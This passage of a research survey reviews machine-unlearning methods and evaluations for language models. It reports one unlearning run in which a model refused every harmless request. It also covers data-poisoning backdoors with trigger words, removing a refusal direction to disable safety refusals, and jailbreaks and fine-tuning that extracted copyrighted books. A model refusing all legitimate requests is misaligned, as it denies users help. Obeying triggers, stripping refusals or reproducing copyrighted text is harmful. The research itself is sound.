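Most relearning tests lack a baseline model that never learned the topic. Rathi and Radford included such models in their tests on medicine. Their largest RMU model needed 13 times less text to catch up than a model trained with the medical tokens removed, but only 1.5 times less than one trained with whole documents removed. Before fine-tuning, the RMU model was much worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models, but its loss then dropped almost immediately, while theirs fell gradually. A tester who looked only at the starting scores would have wrongly concluded that the RMU model knew the least about medicine.

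O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text they had filtered out of the training data, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this better than models protected by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal signals for harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid the circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged, as one would expect if the filtered models had no hidden knowledge to recover. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't very many and that an attacker could easily run a few thousand more, but they expect good training data to be harder to get.

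### Models with knowledge that can be switched off

Filtering produces a separate model for each topic. Shilov and colleagues instead reserve a small share of one model's weights for the topic. Text labeled as biology can change only the reserved weights, which the developer sets to zero after training. The resulting model needed 92 million tokens to relearn biology, as many as the model trained with the strictest filter needed. But every topic needs its own reserved weights, which is impractical if any of a million documents might need to be removed.

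In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) let sources share the removable neurons. In their Wikipedia model, each layer has 500 shared neurons that are active for every text, and a pool of 8,000 removable "sink" neurons. Each article activates 100 of the sinks. The article's title seeds a random number generator that picks them, so the same article always gets the same set.

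Suppose only one article gives the year in which a certain bridge opened. Training on that article adjusts both the shared neurons and the article's sinks to fit this fact. Training on other articles also changes the shared neurons, often in different directions, but disturbs the sinks much less, so the sinks learn the fact first. Once the model predicts the year well, training puts little pressure on the shared neurons to learn it, and any trace they had picked up fades. Facts that appear in many articles stay in the shared neurons because training keeps reinforcing them there. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Memorization Sinks* (2025), used this effect without tying each set of sinks to a source.

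To make the model forget an article, the developer stops activating that article's sinks or permanently sets them to zero. Zeroing them does slight damage to other articles, each of which would lose about one of its 100 sinks on average.

Ghosal and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights on about six million Wikipedia articles and compared it with one retrained without the target articles. When an article's sinks were turned off, the model lost the facts that the retrained model couldn't predict and kept those that appeared in other articles. It also kept some facts that only the deleted article had stated, because the retrained model could infer them too. NPO and gradient ascent damaged the shared facts about as fast as they removed the facts specific to the article.

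A larger test used two models. The first was trained on web text and the seven Harry Potter books, with the books treated as one source, and the second on the web text alone. With the Harry Potter sinks turned off, the first model's loss on the books matched the second's. The two models also matched on 200 fill-in-the-blank questions and resisted optimized prompts about equally well. When both were fine-tuned on part of the books, their losses on the rest fell at about the same rate. The same fine-tuning reversed unlearning done with NPO within ten steps.

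Turning the sinks off also changed the generated text. Given the opening words of the first book, about Mr. and Mrs. Dursley of Privet Drive, the model mentioned Hogwarts and Madame Maxime with its sinks on, but wrote coherently about a city council and a policy proposal with them off. This example compares two settings of one model, so it is weaker evidence of a match with the retrained model than the losses are.

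The Harry Potter result shows only that the books were removed, not the whole topic, since the web text probably discusses the series. The two models could match even if both can still identify Harry. Switching sinks off leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who downloads the model could switch them back on. An open-weight release would need the permanent version. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that unlearning requests have to match the sources chosen before training, and that they haven't tested models much larger than a billion weights.

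### Copying an ignorant model

A model that never learned the topic could also serve as a teacher. Lee and colleagues trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's predictions on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. But when they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. Imitation had changed its behavior, but its weights still held much of what it had learned about Korean.

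The researchers also used distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher's outputs, to train a fresh student from the same teacher. This student started from random weights, so it could learn only from those outputs. It learned Korean about as slowly as the teacher. The pattern was the same with arithmetic, where the models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

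The teacher can be a model that learned the topic and then had it suppressed. Lee and colleagues suppressed Korean in the bilingual model with ordinary unlearning methods and distilled the result into a fresh student. The student resisted relearning much better than its teacher, and in some cases nearly as well as a model trained only on English. Success depends on how well the teacher suppresses the target capability and preserves the rest. In the arithmetic test, a teacher unlearned with RMU had 62% accuracy on the problems it should still solve and 6.8% on those it should not, compared with 80% and 1.3% for a method that flattens the model's predictions. The RMU teacher produced the less robust student.

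Training a fresh student is expensive, so they also tried damaging the suppressed model and then repairing it by distillation. They call this method UNDO. The damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to erase and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, and with both at 1 the student starts from scratch. At $\alpha = 0.6$, each weight keeps 40% of its old value. More damage made the model more robust but took longer to repair.

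At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60–80% of the compute and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. This is still most of the compute needed to train a new model, but many developers already distill large models into cheaper ones, and they could add an unlearning step before distillation.

The results on hazardous knowledge are less impressive. Lee and colleagues applied a mild version, which shrank every weight by a quarter, to Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model with about two billion weights. The model resisted relearning better on WMDP, but its MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar tradeoff. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the short repair, which used text equal to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data.

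### Where the comparison can mislead

Filters miss some of the documents they are meant to remove. According to Shilov and colleagues, the *Deep Ignorance* classifier can catch 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. In a collection with 100,000 hazardous documents, it would miss 2,000 and remove about 125,000 harmless ones. Even a few misses can matter. When Shilov and colleagues tried to filter Spanish out of a set of children's stories, the model's knowledge of Spanish increased quickly once a small share of the Spanish text slipped through.

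A classifier that scores well on a test may still filter pretraining data poorly. Chen and colleagues compared six types of classifier on documents written by a language model, and a prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best. But when they used it as a second check on real pretraining data, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than the one trained on unfiltered data.

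Ignorant models also differ from one another by chance. Cho and colleagues trained three models without the same TOFU authors, changing only the random seed. Their figures imply these probabilities for some answers about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father:

| Answer | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professional videographer | 30% | 6% | 0.2% |
| A respected dermatologist in Taipei | 15% | 41% | 18% |
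| A professional photographer | 2% | 1% | 3% |

If a tester had only model C, an unlearned model that behaved exactly like model A would seem much too fond of videographers. Cho and colleagues therefore measure how far the ignorant models are from each other, and ask whether an unlearned model comes equally close. Their measure, FADE, samples 100 answers to each question from both models:

$$\text{FADE} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_r}\!\left[\log \frac{p_r(x)}{p_u(x)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_u}\!\left[\log \frac{p_u(x)}{p_r(x)}\right].$$

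Here $p_r$ and $p_u$ are the probabilities that the ignorant and unlearned models give to an answer $x$. The score is zero if the models behave identically. None of the five unlearning methods tested came close to the distance between ignorant models. After NPO, the unlearned model gave each of model A's ten most likely answers about the father a probability below one in a billion. Another method, IHL, had nearly perfect forget quality with 20 authors, but the resulting model's most likely answer was the word "the" repeated.

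The choice of reference answer can also mislead. After gradient ascent to make a model forget two authors, its forget quality, expressed as the logarithm of the p-value, improved from −20.73 to −5.03. But the model still reproduced word for word some of the answers it was meant to forget. TOFU's score uses paraphrased answers, and when Cho and colleagues used the original wording, the score fell to −31.05. A score of −5.03 is still a clear failure (a p-value of about 0.00001), but the improvement could have misled someone comparing methods.

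FADE avoids fixed answers, but it compares only behavior. Lee and colleagues' bilingual model would probably have scored close to zero on FADE after imitating the English-only model, yet it relearned Korean quickly. Comparisons can also miss a real deletion. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) gives an example in which the original model and one retrained without the target data are barely distinguishable.

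A model that never learned a topic can still use facts about it in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions from the abstracts of scientific papers, and their models trained on filtered data did well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defense withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

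## Unlearning skills and behavioral dispositions

In chess, a player in check must get the king out of danger. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained models on game records without training them to predict the replies to check. One such model gave about half of its probability to moves that ignored the check, but it had learned most of what makes a good reply from the rest of the game. When there were several legal replies, the one it ranked highest was the move played in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for a fully trained model and 30% by chance.

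A model can pick up a skill from the surrounding material, unlike a birthday or a phone number, so it is hard to say what a model without the skill should look like. It is also impossible to list every answer the skill can produce, because a model that can solve equations can solve ones that nobody has written down. *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students* (2026), which is about making models imitate weak students, similarly contrasts a family of skills spread over many exercises with a discrete set of facts. Parts of an unwanted skill are also usually needed for wanted ones, as arithmetic is for both algebra and recipes.

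Dispositions such as toxicity, flattery or responding to a planted trigger (a word that sets off behavior an attacker has trained into the model) don't come with a ready forget set. To make one for flattery, *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) added a line such as "You are a sycophantic assistant" to ordinary prompts and collected the model's flattering answers, then used a modified version of NPO to unlearn them.

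### Inability, unwillingness and lack of inclination

A model that doesn't write Python might be unable to, or it might decline. Likewise, one that doesn't flatter people might still do it well on request. Evaluations therefore need different tests for whether a model can do something and whether it tends to do it.

| State | Example | Useful tests |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model can't write working Python | New kinds of Python task, and fine-tuning alongside a model that never learned Python |
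| Unwillingness | The model can write Python but declines | Prompts that get around refusals, and the probabilities the model gives to correct and incorrect programs |
| Lack of inclination | The model can write a flattering character but doesn't flatter users | Many ordinary conversations that invite flattery, followed by a direct request for it |

Unlearning a dangerous skill should leave the model unable to perform it. For most dispositions, it seems better to remove the inclination and keep the ability, because a model that couldn't produce or recognize an insult would be bad at moderating a forum or writing a villain. A tester who asks for an insult and gets one therefore learns very little about whether the model is inclined to insult people. Behavior planted to appear only after a trigger word needs a separate test, since ordinary conversations may never contain that word.

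Base models, which have only been through pretraining, may give developers a useful baseline for one kind of sycophancy, dropping a stated answer when the user objects. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured 13 versions of models from five families at different stages of training. They found this habit largely absent from the base models but present in every later version. Base models converse poorly, so they can't show how a good assistant should behave overall.

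### Switching a skill off at run time

*Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (Li, Sun and Weng, 2025) proposes two methods that work at inference time and require no training.

Neuron Adjust starts by running two sets of questions through the model, such as mathematics to forget and Python to keep. For each neuron, it records the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the signal just before the activation function, which determines how strongly the neuron fires. When the model is in use, the method checks whether a new value $v$ looks more like the forget set ($f$) or the retain set ($r$). If it looks more like the forget set, the method usually replaces it with

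$$v' = \mu_r - \sigma_r\,\frac{v - \mu_f}{\sigma_f}.$$

Suppose a neuron averages 3 on mathematics, with a standard deviation of 1, and 0 on Python, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A value of 4 is one standard deviation above the mathematics mean, so the method changes it to −0.5, one standard deviation below the Python mean. This reversal from above the mean to below it acts as an extra penalty. The method adjusts only the small share of neurons whose averages differ most between the two sets.

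Key Space Detection draws a box around the values that the forget questions produce across all the neurons in a layer, extending $\alpha$ standard deviations from each neuron's mean. If a later question's values fall inside the box, the system stops the model and prints "Your query is not valid." In Llama 3 8B, a box with $\alpha$ between 15 and 20 contained all the mathematics questions and none of the coding questions.

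Li, Sun and Weng tested both methods on school mathematics, Python and reading comprehension in seven languages. On most tasks, Key Space Detection lowered the target skill by more than 80% and other skills and general knowledge by less than 10%. These are its results when a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had to forget mathematics and Python together:

| Model | School mathematics | Python | Python, stricter tests | MMLU |
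|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.5% | 61.1% | 51.1% | 64.9% |
| With Key Space Detection | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 64.8% |

Neuron Adjust was less selective. Making the model forget German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also substantially damaged its ability in at least one of the other languages.

Neither method removes anything from the weights. Key Space Detection is a filter that uses the model's internal signals instead of the user's words. Its scores mostly measure how often a question falls inside the box. Roughly one in six mathematics questions fell outside it, assuming those questions were about as hard as the rest.

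The MMLU score is also suspiciously good. MMLU includes several sets of mathematics questions, so a model that had lost its mathematical ability should have scored slightly worse. The box may have learned to recognize the style of one benchmark more than the skill. Li, Sun and Weng acknowledge that their approach can only remove abilities that a dataset captures.

*Reveal and Release* (2025) presents a training-based method. The forget set consisted of the model's own solutions to Python problems, and the retain set was school mathematics, chosen because coding and mathematics activate overlapping neurons. The share of problems solved on the stricter Python tests fell from 56.6% to zero, which the paper describes as near-complete removal. But a solution counts only if it runs and passes its tests, so a model that got every indentation wrong would also score zero. Asking the model what a short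 program prints, or which of two programs is correct, would help rule this out.

### Toxic language and dangerous knowledge

Developers often reduce toxicity with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely and the other less likely. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied what this changes inside GPT-2 medium, a small early model. Much of the model's processing happens in blocks that compute

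$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\,v_i,$$

where $x$ is the hidden state and $\sigma$ is the activation function. For each neuron $i$, the vector $k_i$ determines when it fires and $v_i$ is what it then adds to the hidden state. The researchers found several neurons whose $v_i$ made swear words and insults more likely.

DPO cut the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 but left the toxic neurons' vectors, $k_i$ and $v_i$, almost unchanged. Small changes throughout the model shifted the hidden states $x$ so that these neurons fired less. For example, if $x \cdot k_i$ falls from 2 to −1, the neuron adds almost nothing. Lee, Bai and colleagues could make the model toxic again by reactivating the neurons.

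The paper also reports that every part of the model stayed very close to its original weights after DPO, with cosine similarities above 0.99. This alone is weak evidence that DPO left the toxic features in place, since the same tiny changes halved the toxicity. The drop in the features' firing and the easy reversal are much better evidence that DPO bypassed them rather than removing them. Bypassing them may be enough for a hosted assistant that only needs to lack the inclination to produce toxic text, but not for an open-weight model.

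Atil, Gupta and Passonneau argued in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (May 2026) that toxicity and dangerous knowledge need different training objectives. For dangerous knowledge, they modified RMU to control only the direction of the hidden states, not their length, and to adjust the balance between forgetting and retention automatically. When they used this objective on toxicity, it reduced toxic output by only 2–3%.

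Their separate objective for toxicity reduced it by 6–24%. They trained a probe at each of nine layers to find the direction $d_i$ that best separates toxic from nontoxic text, then penalized the model for

$$\sum_i (h_i \cdot d_i)^2,$$

where $h_i$ is the hidden state of the last token at layer $i$. The penalty is zero when the hidden states have no component along the toxic directions. Each layer needed its own probe because the directions often differed a lot from one layer to another.

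The table gives their combined score, which multiplies forgetting by general ability. Higher is better, and "new" means the objective designed for that target.

| Model | Knowledge: untouched | RMU | New | Toxicity: untouched | RMU | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
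| Olmo 3 7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

RMU did not help with toxicity in any model, while the probe-based objective helped in all four, but only slightly in three. Llama scored zero, almost certainly because its general ability fell to chance, since even a model that has forgotten nothing scores 0.29.

The results support the claim that one objective doesn't suit both targets, but they don't establish why. The toxicity objective used labeled examples to identify the relevant directions, while RMU used a random direction. Testing the probe-based objective on dangerous knowledge would have made the comparison fairer. It is also unclear whether unlearning removed the toxicity or only made it undetectable by the probes, which a relearning test could help settle.

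### Derived capabilities

Training data can give a model abilities that go well beyond the data itself, which Yoon and colleagues call derived capabilities. In their example, a developer trains a model without permission on mathematical reasoning written by another company's model, and the developer's model gets better at mathematics. The other company then demands that the developer unlearn the data. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word "unlearning" for matching a model retrained without the data.

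A developer could make a model fail on every problem in an unauthorized training set without removing the general problem-solving skill the model gained from it. Suppose the model solves 70% of new problems, and a model retrained without the set would solve 55%. If the goal is to match the retrained model, the unlearned model should also solve about 55%. If it still solves 70%, it has kept the benefit of the data, even if it refuses every original problem. If it solves only 30%, it has lost ability it could have gained from legitimate sources.

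This makes the test unusually demanding because the developer has to estimate what the model would have learned anyway. The estimate is worth a lot of money to both companies. Yoon and colleagues recommend testing on new problems that share no prompts with the forget set.

### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning gives a cleaner test of derived behavior, because the tester knows exactly which examples caused it. An attacker alters a small part of the training data to change what the model does later. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, poisoned image classifiers and language models, then gave eight unlearning methods all of the poisoned examples as the forget set. They used several attacks:

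- Targeted poisoning makes an image classifier mislabel particular pictures.
- A backdoor makes a language model give the attacker's chosen sentiment label to any text containing a trigger word, such as "Disney".
- Indiscriminate poisoning lowers an image classifier's accuracy in general.
- Gaussian poisoning adds random noise that barely affects performance but leaves a measurable trace.

For the last attack, the tester keeps a record of the noise $\xi$ added to each example and computes

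$$I = \frac{g \cdot \xi}{\epsilon\,\lVert g \rVert},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the scale of the noise and $g$ describes how the model's loss changes as the clean example changes. If the model was never trained on the noise, these values average about zero. With 1,000 poisoned examples, chance alone would rarely push the average beyond 0.06 in either direction, so an average of 0.3 after unlearning would be clear evidence that the noise still influenced the model. The test needs only one trained model, while some other audits need hundreds.

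None of the eight methods removed the effects of every attack, even with a fairly large computing budget. How well a method worked depended on the attack and the task. Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that the methods currently offer limited benefit over retraining.

This is strong evidence against the methods, because an incomplete forget set can't explain the failures. Retraining without the poisoned examples would have removed the behavior. However, the backdoor experiment used language models to classify sentiment, so it is weaker evidence about triggers in a general-purpose assistant.

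Real victims of poisoning usually have a harder problem, since they may find only some of the poisoned examples. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that retraining without the examples they found then brings the trigger back, because the undiscovered ones are still in the data. Removing the trigger therefore requires more than reproducing the retrained model exactly.

### MUDMAN and resistance to relearning

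Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, ran hundreds of small experiments to find out which parts of an unlearning method make recovery by fine-tuning harder. They combined the best ones:

- Meta-learning: MUDMAN trains a copy of the model on the forget set, calculates the unlearning update from that copy, and applies it to the main model. The researchers suspect that ordinary unlearning quickly makes the relevant circuits dormant, after which training can't find them to erase them. The copy keeps them active.
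- Disruption masking: MUDMAN changes a weight only if the change should also help on the retain set. If forgetting requires lowering a weight and the retain set favors raising it, the weight stays as it is.
- Normalization: MUDMAN rescales the unlearning updates to a constant size, since they otherwise shrink as the process goes on.

The updates are also limited to the first layer of each MLP block, which determines whether its neurons fire.

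*Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* tested the method on Python and on biology text, using three models with between 14 million and about a billion weights. After unlearning, each model was fine-tuned on the forget set to measure how much of the ability returned. MUDMAN did 40% better than TAR, an earlier tamper-resistant method, although the comparison left out TAR's initial noise-adding step for simplicity. Disruption masking accounted for most of the gain.

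It is less clear that MUDMAN makes a model ignorant of Python. In one experiment with the smallest model, the loss on Python was still about 8.5 after 300 relearning steps, only moderately better than the loss of about 10.8 from guessing uniformly among the model's roughly 50,000 tokens. A model that had never seen Python would probably have learned the common brackets and keywords by then. Sondej and colleagues explain that a neuron that never fires can't be retrained, so the method may work partly by blocking learning. They acknowledge that their tests can't show whether the ability is gone or just harder to recover.

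The Python experiment also used Wikipedia text as its retain set, which protects English but can't show whether the model kept related skills such as mathematics or other programming languages.

Sondej and colleagues had only partial success in unlearning a disposition, cruelty. They used questions and answers about animal abuse as the forget set and harmless answers as the retain set. Disruption masking helped somewhat, but meta-learning didn't. They suggest that cruelty may be "shallower" than the skills and knowledge in their other experiments. They measured how improbable the cruel text remained after relearning, which doesn't show whether the model would be kinder on other subjects.

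### When unlearning changes other behavior

Unlearning a topic can also change a model's dispositions by accident or design. *Beyond Forgetting* reports what happened when researchers replaced RMU's random direction with a meaningful one, found by training a probe to separate, for example, true answers from false ones. The models had to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity, but their behavior on unrelated tasks changed too:

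| Behavior | Model | Before | Random direction | Chosen direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on a truthfulness test | Zephyr-7B | 39.0% | 38.4% | 44.9% |
| Negative reviews labeled positive | Zephyr-7B | 13.3% | 16.8% | 44.9% |
| Harmless requests refused | Llama 3 8B | 3.8% | 4.8% | 100.0% |

The Llama model in the last row refused every harmless instruction it was tested on. This is alarming because the usual tests would have suggested that the unlearning had succeeded. The model's accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 58.7% to 31.8%, while its MMLU score fell only from 63.8% to 62.5%.

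The researchers could also do the reverse by removing the part of the hidden states along the chosen direction. When they did this with the refusal direction, Llama's refusals of harmful requests fell from 98.1% to 1.9%. An unlearning method meant to make a model safer could therefore remove another safeguard.

Using a random direction usually had little effect on these behaviors, but after one such run, Mistral-7B answered neither "positive" nor "negative" for 93.2% of positive reviews.

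### A worked test of a forgotten skill

Suppose a developer wants a model to lose the ability to write Python but keep its other skills. The tester needs the original model, the unlearned model and an ignorant model that saw almost no Python but is otherwise about equally capable. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Measure | Original | Ignorant | Unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|
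| Short functions, like those in the forget set | 70% | 5% | 0% |
| New tasks, such as finding bugs and predicting output | 64% | 20% | 45% |
| JavaScript functions | 66% | 61% | 46% |
| School mathematics | 75% | 74% | 73% |
| Python text needed to reach 60% on the new tasks | None | 40 million tokens | 4 million tokens |
| Text needed to learn an invented language | 50 million tokens | 50 million tokens | 52 million tokens |

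The unlearned model does far better than the ignorant one on the new tasks, so it has kept much of its Python skill and has mainly stopped writing short functions. The first row alone would wrongly suggest complete forgetting. The model's mathematics is fine, but it has lost more JavaScript than ignorance of Python can explain, which is over-forgetting.

Deeb and Roger's method of fine-tuning on some facts and testing on others doesn't carry over to skills, because practicing some Python tasks teaches a model to do others. The tester therefore needs the ignorant model as a baseline for how fast a model can learn Python for the first time. Marosi and Antal trained a seven-billion-parameter model with 97% of the text about Rust, another programming language, filtered out. When they restored the text, the model closed half of its accuracy gap with 2.1% of the data that an ordinary model had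 needed to reach the same level from scratch. The model's general progress had made Rust much easier to learn, so the ignorant model in the test must match the others in general ability.

Chess models that had never learned to answer check needed 5 to 20 times more data to learn the skill than models that had learned and then lost it, even though both started from the same level of performance. After gradient ascent, the skill returned within 12 steps of training on positions that didn't involve check, while models that had never learned it barely improved. The gap was much smaller for grammatical agreement in ordinary text, where the removal methods had not lowered the skill as far.

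In the Python example, part of the tenfold difference comes from the unlearned model's higher starting score. It would be fairer to count tokens only from the point where the ignorant model also reaches 45%. If it takes 10 million tokens to get there, it needs another 30 million to reach 60%, which is still 7.5 times the 4 million that the unlearned model needs.

The invented language tests whether the unlearned model just learns everything faster or slower. It could use Python's vocabulary with the meanings shuffled, as Marosi and Antal created a rule of equal difficulty by shuffling the correct replies to check. Here the models learn the invented language at nearly the same speed, so the unlearned model's fast relearning of Python is good evidence that it had kept the skill.

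## Exact wording and factual content in copyrighted and personal text

A novelist and a hospital patient might both ask a developer to make a model forget a text, but they want different things removed. Copyright protects expression, not facts, so the novelist can object if the model recites a chapter, but usually not if it summarizes the plot. The patient is harmed when the model reveals the fact, whatever the wording. If the medical record of Anna Keller (an invented patient) lists epilepsy, she gains nothing when the model stops quoting the record but still gives the diagnosis in other words.

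### Measuring memorized wording

Tests of verbatim memorization usually split a passage of training text in two. The tester gives the model the first part (the prefix) and checks whether it continues with the second (the suffix). Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, calculate the probability that the model writes the whole suffix exactly:

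$$p_z = \prod_{t=a+1}^{a+j} p(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1}),$$

where the first $a$ tokens of the passage $z$ are the prefix and the next $j$ are the suffix. If a suffix has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the result is 0.684, so the model would complete the passage about two times in three.

The usual suffix has 50 tokens. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.9, it will reproduce the suffix 0.5% of the time. At 0.5 per token, the chance is less than one in a quadrillion. Cooper and colleagues therefore count a passage as memorized if $p_z$ is at least 0.1%. They checked this threshold on a novel published after the models' training. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, every passage had a $p_z$ below one in a quadrillion.

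Exact matching misses copies with small changes, which would matter to a publisher about as much as exact copies. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives an example in which the exact suffix had a probability of zero, while versions within five edits of it had a combined probability of 86%.

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, proposed a measure that doesn't depend on a prefix from the text. They search for the shortest prompt $x^*$ that makes a model write a text $y$ exactly, and compare the two lengths in tokens:

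$$\text{compression ratio} = \frac{|y|}{|x^*|}.$$

A text counts as memorized if it has more tokens than the shortest prompt found that makes the model produce it, so that the ratio of text length to prompt length is above 1. If an 8-token prompt produces a 26-token quotation, the ratio is 3.25. If the shortest prompt found has 40 tokens, the ratio is 0.65, and the prompt may just spell out the quotation. The search can miss shorter prompts, so a low ratio is weak evidence that the model hasn't memorized the text. A high ratio can also mislead, since a model can count from 1 to 200 on request without having memorized any document.

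Neither measure works well for personal facts. Suppose a model completes the six-token prompt "Anna Keller's diagnosis is" with "epilepsy", which takes two tokens. The compression ratio is only 0.33, even though the model outputs the diagnosis she wanted removed.

### How much of a book a model can reproduce

Cooper and colleagues measured how much of 200 books 14 open-weight models could reproduce. The table shows how much of each of two books was in suffixes that a model would reproduce with at least the stated probability. One of the two, *Sandman Slim*, is by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

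| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% |

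A model's average memorization rate can hide large differences between books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, a pirated book collection, but nearly all of one book in it, George Orwell's *1984*. Models of similar size also differed a lot. At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce 49.1% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B.

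The percentages depend on the test as well as the model. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, Llama 3.1 70B's percentage rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. The longer prefixes probably revealed real memorization, because they didn't make every book extractable and produced no matches in the novel published after training.

Cooper and colleagues also got Llama 3.1 70B to generate almost all of the first *Harry Potter* novel. The generated text scored 0.992 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match.

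Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four deployed models in August and September 2025. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, in the same order as in the book. The last three columns give the longest such passage, in words:

| Model | Share of *Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sorcerer's Stone* | *The Hobbit* | *A Game of Thrones* |
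|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | 8,835 | 1,091 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | 571 | 138 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | 1,816 | 836 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | 205 | 0 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced more than 94% of *1984* and of two books in the public domain, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. But most of the experiments with the eleven books under copyright recovered 10% or less. Even a small share can be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 produced came to about 3,700 words. None of the models continued a novel published in July 2025, after their training.

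Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model, so the table doesn't rank the models by how much they had memorized. GPT-4.1's low score for *Sorcerer's Stone* partly reflects refusal, because the model refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 complied only after a jailbreak, a prompt meant to bypass refusals, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 didn't need one.

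Fine-tuning can also get past the safeguards of deployed models. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 on 81 books. Fine-tuning the models on other books by the same authors activated verbatim recall of the test books. As in Deeb and Roger's relearning test, the fine-tuning data didn't include the recalled text, so the models must have kept it in their weights.

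### Scoring words and facts separately

MUSE, a benchmark introduced by Shi, Lee and colleagues (2024), has one score for wording and another for facts. For verbatim memorization, the tester gives the model the start of a forgotten passage and measures how much its continuation overlaps with the real one. For knowledge memorization, the tester asks questions about the passage and measures the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones. With $f$ as the model and ROUGE as the overlap score, these are

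$$\text{Verbatim} = \operatorname{mean}_{x}\ \text{ROUGE}\big(f(x_{\text{start}}),\, x_{\text{rest}}\big), \qquad \text{Knowledge} = \operatorname{mean}_{(q,a)}\ \text{ROUGE}\big(f(q),\, a\big).$$

MUSE treats unlearning as successful when the model scores low on both reproducing a text's exact wording and recalling its facts. This standard suits a patient's record much better than a news article, because a newspaper doesn't own the events it reports.

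Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called DUSK. They invented 120 professors and described them in five documents, each in a different style. Sixty of the professors appear in every document, and each document also has 12 of its own. When a developer deletes one document, the model should lose that document's phrasing and the facts about its 12 professors, but keep the facts about the 60 shared ones.

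They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on all five documents and then tried to make it forget one. All the scores below are ROUGE-L, out of 100:

| Model | Wording of the deleted document | Facts found only there | Facts also found elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.8 | 83.8 | 98.6 |
| Retrained without the document | 35.5 | 5.2 | 98.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 22.5 | 24.3 | 50.7 |
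| NPO | 40.5 | 43.0 | 73.4 |
| NPO with training on the retain set | 29.9 | 27.1 | 54.4 |
| RMU | 44.5 | 55.1 | 74.0 |

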